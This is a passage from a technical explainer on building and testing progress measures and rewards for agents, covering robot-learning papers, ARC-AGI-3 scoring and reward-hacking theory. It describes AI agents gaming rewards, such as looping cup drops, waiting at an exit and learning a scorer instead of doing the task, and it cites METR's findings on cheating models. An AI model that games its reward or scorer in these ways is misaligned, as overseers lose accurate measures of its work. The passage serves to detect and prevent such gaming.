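To supply the stage automatically, the researchers put Robometer in a loop with general vision-language models. One model breaks the written instruction into steps and describes what the scene should look like after the current step. Robometer scores the frames since that step began, and a second model checks whether the step is complete before the loop moves on. This reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 without retraining it. But an agent with a hidden objective has no written instruction, so it would have to guess the plan, and the second model would then check only whether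 the guessed steps were complete.

### Estimates that hardly move

A progress estimate can be roughly right and still be useless for judging individual actions. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, compared progress models on 4,096 recordings of a simulated robot arm, 2,204 of them successful. They divided the recordings into overlapping chunks of ten actions and kept a chunk only if the estimated progress was higher at its end than at its start. They then trained a new policy to imitate those chunks.

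The models LRM and R²VLM estimated no change in progress for 76.7% and 79.5% of the chunks, respectively. LRM can output only values from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The average recording lasts about 390 frames, so even if progress were perfectly steady and the episode succeeded, LRM's estimate would change only about once every 39 frames. About 74% of ten-action chunks would then show no change, so rounding alone can explain most of LRM's zeros. R²VLM often repeated an early estimate for many frames.

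Policies trained on the chunks these two models selected succeeded 38.6% and 41.5% of the time, less often than a policy trained on everything (44.2%).

The researchers' own method, the Agentic Reward System, uses a general vision-language model without further training. The model first writes a timeline of events in the recording. Then, in a separate conversation, it checks the timeline against close-ups of the frames and draws a progress curve. Selecting chunks this way raised success to 57.9%, 13.7 points higher than with no selection. These figures are each policy's best result during training, chosen on the same tests. At the end of training, the advantage was 11.5 points.

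When Hu and colleagues also told the system whether each recording ended in success, the policy's success rate rose to 62.2%. Keeping all the successful recordings and discarding the failures gave 52.6%, so assessing what happened within episodes as well as their outcomes worked better than using outcomes alone.

The outcome label changed the curves only slightly on the 3,098 recordings where the system reached the same verdict with and without it. In successes, the share of intervals without an increase went from 21.7% to 21.5%. In failures, the share with an increase went from 27.0% to 23.4%. Even with the label, the system didn't give every success a steadily rising curve or every failure a flat one. The comparison excludes the 998 recordings where the verdicts differed or couldn't be compared, including those where the label corrected a wrong verdict and so probably helped most.

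On a real robot that fastened screws, the label raised success only from 81.5% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.597).

### Drops, stalls and recoveries

Suppose a robot is moving a cup to a shelf and drops it back onto the table. Elapsed time keeps increasing during the drop, so a model's progress estimate may rise just as progress falls if the model was trained on time labels. Progress is clearly lower after the drop than before it, but nobody can say exactly how much lower.

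Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use such comparisons for training. Annotators mark where an event happens and choose a reference frame, usually just before it. The event then limits what the model should estimate:

| Event | What the estimate should do |
|---|---|
| The task stalls | stay close to the reference value |
| The robot loses progress and regains it | fall below both the reference and the recovered value |
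| Nothing further is achieved before the recording ends | not rise above the reference value |
| The robot loses progress and never regains it | fall below the reference value |

For a loss and recovery, the penalty on an estimate p_t during the loss is

[p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m]₊²,

where p_a is the estimate before the drop, p_r the estimate after the recovery and m a safety margin. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If p_a is 0.6, p_r is 0.65 and m is 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 with the cup on the table incurs a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, and any estimate of 0.5 or less incurs none.

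Steady successes still get time labels, which set the scale. Both kinds of supervision mattered. In a test on four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues used the estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping and averaged the agents' success rate over all of training. The average was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with preferences between whole recordings added, and 36.7% with the event comparisons added instead. A model trained further on comparisons alone agreed with them most often, but its estimates varied by only 0.002 within a recording, too little to guide an agent.

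Even the combined model often misjudged losses. On recordings with a loss that the robot never recovered from, it satisfied 54.5% of the comparisons, compared with 41.6% for time labels alone.

A version of Event2Reward with more training data and a newer base model also helped real robots learn. After 30 minutes of training, robots using it averaged 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% using Robometer and 23.3% using the outcome reward alone.

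The cup example also shows why a measure that can't fall is unsafe as a reward. If the program rewards increases and ignores decreases, the agent can collect extra reward by repeatedly dropping the cup and picking it up, like the bicycle that rode in circles. If the estimate stays at its highest value so far in the episode, repeating the loop adds no reward, but the agent still isn't penalized for dropping the cup.

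The potential that helped the Mountain Car agent also never decreased, but it covered all of training rather than one episode. The agent therefore received a reward for each new distance only once, and the potential was not an estimate of the car's current position.

### Choosing recordings, and when to do without

For a first version, a practitioner should record several people completing the task by different routes, so that one player's habit, such as lighting the lamp, isn't mistaken for progress. They should also hide clocks and step counters, and cut out menus and idle time. Maksyuta and colleagues attribute slightly weaker results from training on full playthroughs to uninformative stretches like these.

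Failures are worth including if the training method can identify the useful parts. On the screw-fastening robot, Hu and colleagues found that a policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 58.0% of trials. Adding every recording of the robot's own attempts reduced the success rate to 50.5%, while adding only the chunks their system selected raised it to 72.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

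A failed episode should never get time labels that end at 1. It is better used for event comparisons, which needn't take long to annotate for a new task. Nie and colleagues adapted their model to each real-robot task with five clean successes and five flawed attempts, and annotating the flawed ones took about a minute. Their general model had already been trained on a much larger collection, in which 46,958 of the 72,592 recordings were failures.

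A progress estimate can't be learned from failed recordings alone, because the order of their frames shows what tends to happen next but not what counts as success. An agent in an unseen ARC-AGI-3 game has no successful recordings, so it would need a scorer trained on other games that also works on this one. The results on Catrap's level 3 suggest caution about relying on such transfer.

The estimate is also unreliable when the goal may differ from the one in the recordings. Hu and colleagues showed models recordings of a robot moving one object while the instruction named another. Robometer ordered frames almost perfectly when the instruction was correct, with a correlation of 0.983, but when the instruction was wrong, its progress estimate still rose for 76% of the recording's duration. It had learned to score competent movement highly whether or not that movement served the goal.

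The progress estimate should not replace the final judgment of whether an episode succeeded. Zhang and colleagues cut some recordings short so that every visible action was correct but the task was unfinished. On these recordings, TOPReward's estimates were off by 50.3 points on average and Robometer's by 32.7. The test was small, but an agent trained on such an estimate could learn to stop before finishing the task.

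## How to test a progress measure and the outcome it relies on

A progress estimate can rise smoothly throughout a recording and still have little to do with the goal, as Robometer's did when the robot was moving the wrong object. To find such mistakes, a designer has to create situations where a good measure and a bad one would give different values.

### Six tests

The designer should run these tests in environments whose goals they know, even if the agent will later work in places where nobody knows the goal.

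1. Change only a distractor. Compare two situations that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as whether the lamp is lit. If the values differ, the measure pays for that detail. Try a distractor that changes at random and one that advances by itself too, since noisy televisions and status bars can fool a measure that ignores a lamp.

2. Repeat a loop. Bring the agent back to the same state several times. The value should return to where it was. If it is higher after every round, the agent can raise it without limit. Test the actual reward as well, because even a sound measure pays for loops if the program rewards only its increases.

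3. Undo a useful step. The value should rise with the step and fall by the same amount when the agent reverses it. A measure that keeps rising can't register lost progress, and one that first falls and then rises points the wrong way. Repeat the test at different stages of the task.

4. Compare idle, random and successful episodes. The successful ones should score highest. If an idle agent scores as well as a successful one, the measure probably tracks time or activity.

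5. Predict the outcome from the middle. In environments that played no part in building the measure, record its value at the same step of many episodes. Then pick one episode that the agent went on to win and one that it went on to lose. The test result is the probability that the win had the higher value, counting ties as half. A useless measure gets 50%. Using the same step in every episode prevents a measure from looking informative just because it tracks time.

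6. Retest after optimisation. Train an agent on the measure and compare its true success rate with the rate before training. The measure fails if its value rises while success stays flat or falls. One check early in training isn't enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point to experiments in which true reward at first rose along with the measure and then collapsed.

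The first and third tests need someone who knows which details are irrelevant and which steps are useful. The loop test only requires recognising when a state has recurred. The last three tests need a reliable outcome.

### Three measures in the corridor

We can apply the tests to three measures in the key corridor:

- Changed frames is the number of presses so far that changed the screen, with the step counter masked.
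- Tile progress is the share of the distance to the exit that the agent has covered. In cell x, it is 1 − (5 − x)/3.
- Action progress is 1 − d/7, where d is the number of steps still needed, including any detour for the key.

In the fourth test, the idle agent presses the lamp button 20 times and the successful agent follows the seven-step solution. The figures for random play are exact averages over all possible sequences of presses. The fifth test uses random episodes that are still running after ten steps.

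| Test | What should happen | Changed frames | Tile progress | Action progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lamp button once | no change | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step right and back ten times | no net change | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Step left toward the key, then back | a rise, then an equal fall | +1, then +1 | −0.33, then +0.33 | +0.14, then −0.14 |
| Final value when idle, random, successful | success is highest | 20, 17.9, 7 | 0, 0.16, 1 | 0, 0.24, 1 |
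| Rank a later win above a later failure at step 10 | well above 50% | 45% | 43% | 88% |
| Train for the highest final value | the agent wins | it can press the lamp button 20 times | it can wait at the exit without the key | it wins |

The changed frames measure fails every test. Tile progress passes the first, second and fourth, so a designer who ran only those might accept it. It fails the third because it predicts the outcome worse than a coin toss does, since an agent that is near the exit after ten steps usually doesn't have the key. It would have passed if the designer had run the third test only after the agent took the key, when walking right is progress.

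The 88% for action progress can be calculated without sampling, but a designer would normally have to estimate such a figure from recorded episodes. A hundred random episodes would include about eight wins, giving a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish action progress from tile progress, but not to choose between two good measures.

Action progress passes every test in this corridor, but its formula was designed for this corridor's goal. In the lookalike corridor, where the shortest solution is right, right, lamp, the same formula gives −0.14, −0.29 and −0.29 for those three steps, so the measure is lower when the agent succeeds than when it starts. The fifth test therefore needs unseen environments, which should differ in their goals as well as their layouts.

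### Counting tiles or counting actions

In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used the same distinction to grade AI models in mazes. They told each model to reach a goal tile without explaining what the keys, doors, switches and gates did, so only the mechanisms were hidden, not the goal.

They define progress as

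p = 1 − d(s_T) / d(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state, s_T is the state in which the episode ends and d is the remaining distance to the goal. For tile progress, d counts grid cells and ignores the mechanisms. If the goal is ten tiles away at the start, an agent that ends beside it scores 0.9, even if a locked door is in the way and the key is on the far side of the maze. For action progress, d counts every turn, move, pickup and toggle still needed. Taking the right key shortens that list, so the agent gets credit for it without anyone having to name the key as a subgoal.

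Tile progress and action progress rank the two failed corridor episodes from the first section in opposite orders. The agent that ended in cell 4 with the key gets 0.67 for tile progress and 0.86 for action progress. The agent that ended on the exit without the key gets 1 for tile progress and −0.43 for action progress.

Guruprasad and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B on the same 50 mazes. The models succeeded in 6 of the 150 episodes, and all three failed on the same 45 mazes. With so few successes, most of the information about performance comes from action progress, the only one of the two measures for which the researchers report results.

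| Shortest solution | Episodes | Solved | Average action progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 30 actions | 39 | 5 | 0.287 |
| 31 to 45 | 30 | 1 | 0.240 |
| 46 to 60 | 15 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 61 or more | 66 | 0 | 0.070 |

The paper says that agents generally failed about halfway through a solution, but these averages, about 0.17 across all 150 episodes, suggest that most failed much earlier. A low positive score isn't evidence of understanding, since random presses average 0.24 in the corridor.

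The score also couldn't explain the failures. No model solved any of the 105 episodes that included a switch and a gate. The action logs show that in 38 of these episodes the agent stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate. The models flipped a switch only twice in all 105 episodes. They did more with keys and doors, which look more familiar, opening 15 doors.

We shouldn't use these results to rank the models, because action progress and the number of solved mazes put them in opposite orders. The models also had to work from images alone, a condition the researchers chose because it was hard. On 15 separate mazes, removing a text description of the current state had cut the number of solved episodes from 27 of 45 to 5 of 45.

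To calculate action progress, a program searches through every combination of position, direction, inventory and door or gate setting until it finds the shortest route to the goal. This requires the goal and all the rules, so it doesn't work when the objective is hidden from the designer as well as the agent. The best use of such a measure is to check other measures. A designer can test which of the signals available to an agent follow action progress in mazes like these, then use those signals where action progress can't be calculated.

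The same kind of search can confirm that something is a distractor. Guruprasad and colleagues remove one mechanism at a time and flag it as decorative if the maze can still be solved.

### A score that counts only completed levels

ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score doesn't estimate partial progress at all. Under the current rules, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h and a are again the human and agent action counts. An unfinished level scores 0. Taking 100 actions against a human's 10 gives 1%, and winning in the corridor on step 20 when the human needed 7 steps gives (7/20)², or about 12%.

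Published versions of this formula differ. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, as in the formula quoted earlier. That would allow a level score of up to 1.32, although its text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, caps the level score itself at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, also applies the cap after squaring. Courtis and colleagues settled the matter by reproducing all 1,296 level scores they recalculated from published scorecards. The two versions differ only when an agent uses at least 7% fewer actions than the human, so the earlier calculations for slow agents still hold.

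The official test has a fivefold limit on actions, so a completed level scores at least (1/5)², or 4%, and the 1% example can't occur there.

The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If there are two middle values, the higher one counts. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level a player could miss the shortest solution through an unlucky early choice, so the old baseline rewarded luck. The new baseline still depends on few people in some levels. Only two of the twelve people who tried the game sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the higher of their two action counts.

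Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its game score is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (S₁ + 2S₂ + … + nS_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The total score is the average over all games. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth as much as the first three together. An agent that completes five levels with the maximum of 1.15 on each would have a weighted average of 82%, but the first expression limits its score to 15/21, or 71%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that uses the same scoring rule, points out that efficiency on one level can make up for inefficiency on another but never for an unsolved level.

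A score of 100% therefore requires slightly less than matching or beating the median human on every level, which is how ARC Prize describes it. An agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first five levels of that game can use 26% more actions than the human on the last level and still get 100%.

The score also can't distinguish between agents at the top. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 100.0 on the 25 public games with 44% of the human number of actions, but an agent that matched the human on every level would also score 100.0. *VISTA* also reports total actions for this reason. The Foundation doesn't treat results on the public games as evidence of general progress, because developers can study those games, which are easier than the private ones.

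At the low end of the scale, every agent that completes no level scores 0, whether it ran out of actions just before completing one or pressed the same useless button throughout. A small positive score can also mislead. An agent that completed only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would score 4.8% if all the games had six levels. Someone who wants to know how far a weak agent got needs the action logs or a measure like action progress.

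### The limits of testing

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a measure is safe to optimise, because they cover only the behaviour that somebody tried. Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could have a guarantee. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the first return and worsens the second.

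Action progress fails this standard, although it passed all six tests in the key corridor. Suppose the agent receives its final action progress as a reward at the end of each episode. A policy that always carries the key to cell 4 and stops there never wins but earns 0.86. A policy that wins half of its episodes and presses the lamp button throughout the rest earns only 0.5 on average. An agent that finds the best possible policy will still win every time, but one that is still learning could get worse at the task while its reward goes up.

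Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If policies can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards, another is worst under both, and a coin toss decides which to follow. As the chance of following the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily under both rewards. Any other policy has the same return as some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If those mixtures differ, the two rewards give opposite rankings of the policy and a mixture halfway between them. To avoid this for every policy, the rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

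The theorem also covers policies without memory, and it still applies if we consider only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but finding it takes care. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, because the robot would then prefer cleaning just the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one.

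They admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because a hackable measure may never cause trouble if training doesn't reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, which is a good reason to keep the sixth test.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a standard that is easier to apply. It defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If random play is the base policy in the corridor, final tile progress has a correlation of about 0.44 with winning, because every win ends at the exit. But an agent trained on tile progress can learn to walk straight to the exit and wait, which lowers the success rate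 from 8.5% to 0. A positive correlation in recorded episodes is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to use as a reward.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

Retesting after optimisation can be expensive, because somebody has to train an agent for each measure. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that avoids this. It first converts each reward function into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then samples transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards. The distance is

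√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping, scale and a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. In the corridor, the plain outcome reward and the same reward with shaping based on −d/7 are at distance 0. In the paper's experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would do, even in environments that weren't used to calculate the distance.

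Calculating EPIC requires the value of both rewards on every sampled transition, but the true reward is unavailable when the objective is hidden. A verdict at the end of each episode isn't enough unless somebody can also say which transitions would produce it. EPIC is therefore another tool for test environments whose goals the designer knows. Like the original shaping theorem, it doesn't cover novelty bonuses unless the agent's history counts as part of the state.

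The designer must also choose which transitions to sample, and the result depends on that choice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's conversion step evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. In the corridor, for example, this step might evaluate the reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 4.

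A small distance also guarantees less than it appears to. The original paper proves that EPIC limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But a distance is *sound* only if a small value guarantees that this loss is small compared with the range of returns that policies can achieve, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. If that range is narrow, a loss that looks small could be the whole difference between the best policy and the worst.

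### When the outcome itself is wrong

The tests that use outcomes assume that the verdicts are correct. But each verdict comes from a program, a sensor or a person that can make mistakes, so the outcome signal is, strictly, a proxy too.

Mistakes in detecting wins do the most harm when wins are rare. Suppose an agent wins once in 10,000 episodes, and the software wrongly reports a win in one of every 1,000 failed episodes. About ten of every eleven reported wins are then false, and an agent that learns from those reports will mostly learn how to trigger the mistake. Liew found, for example, that ARC-AGI-3's software was counting crashes as wins. A judge that can't see the environment has a similar weakness, which is how Sensi gave itself high marks for false theories.

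A designer can test the verdict much as they would test a progress measure. *ARC-AGI-3* replays recorded wins and losses to check that the software reproduces them, and runs a random agent for a million steps to check that it never beats a level beyond the easy opening ones. It also helps to test near misses, such as reaching the exit without the key, and to inspect a sample of reported wins by hand, starting with the unusually short ones. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions. The cap prevents the exploit from dominating the game's score, but the agent still earns the maximum for that level.

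Even if the software records everything correctly, people have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures to more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. With a range this wide, a single figure would reflect the counting rule more than the model. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and report how much the estimate changes under the alternatives.

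In August 2026, METR judged that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked. To detect a policy that has learned to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task, a designer needs a second check on success that isn't used in training and that the agent can't inspect. If the scorer and the second check disagree more often as training continues, the designer should stop using the scorer as a reward.
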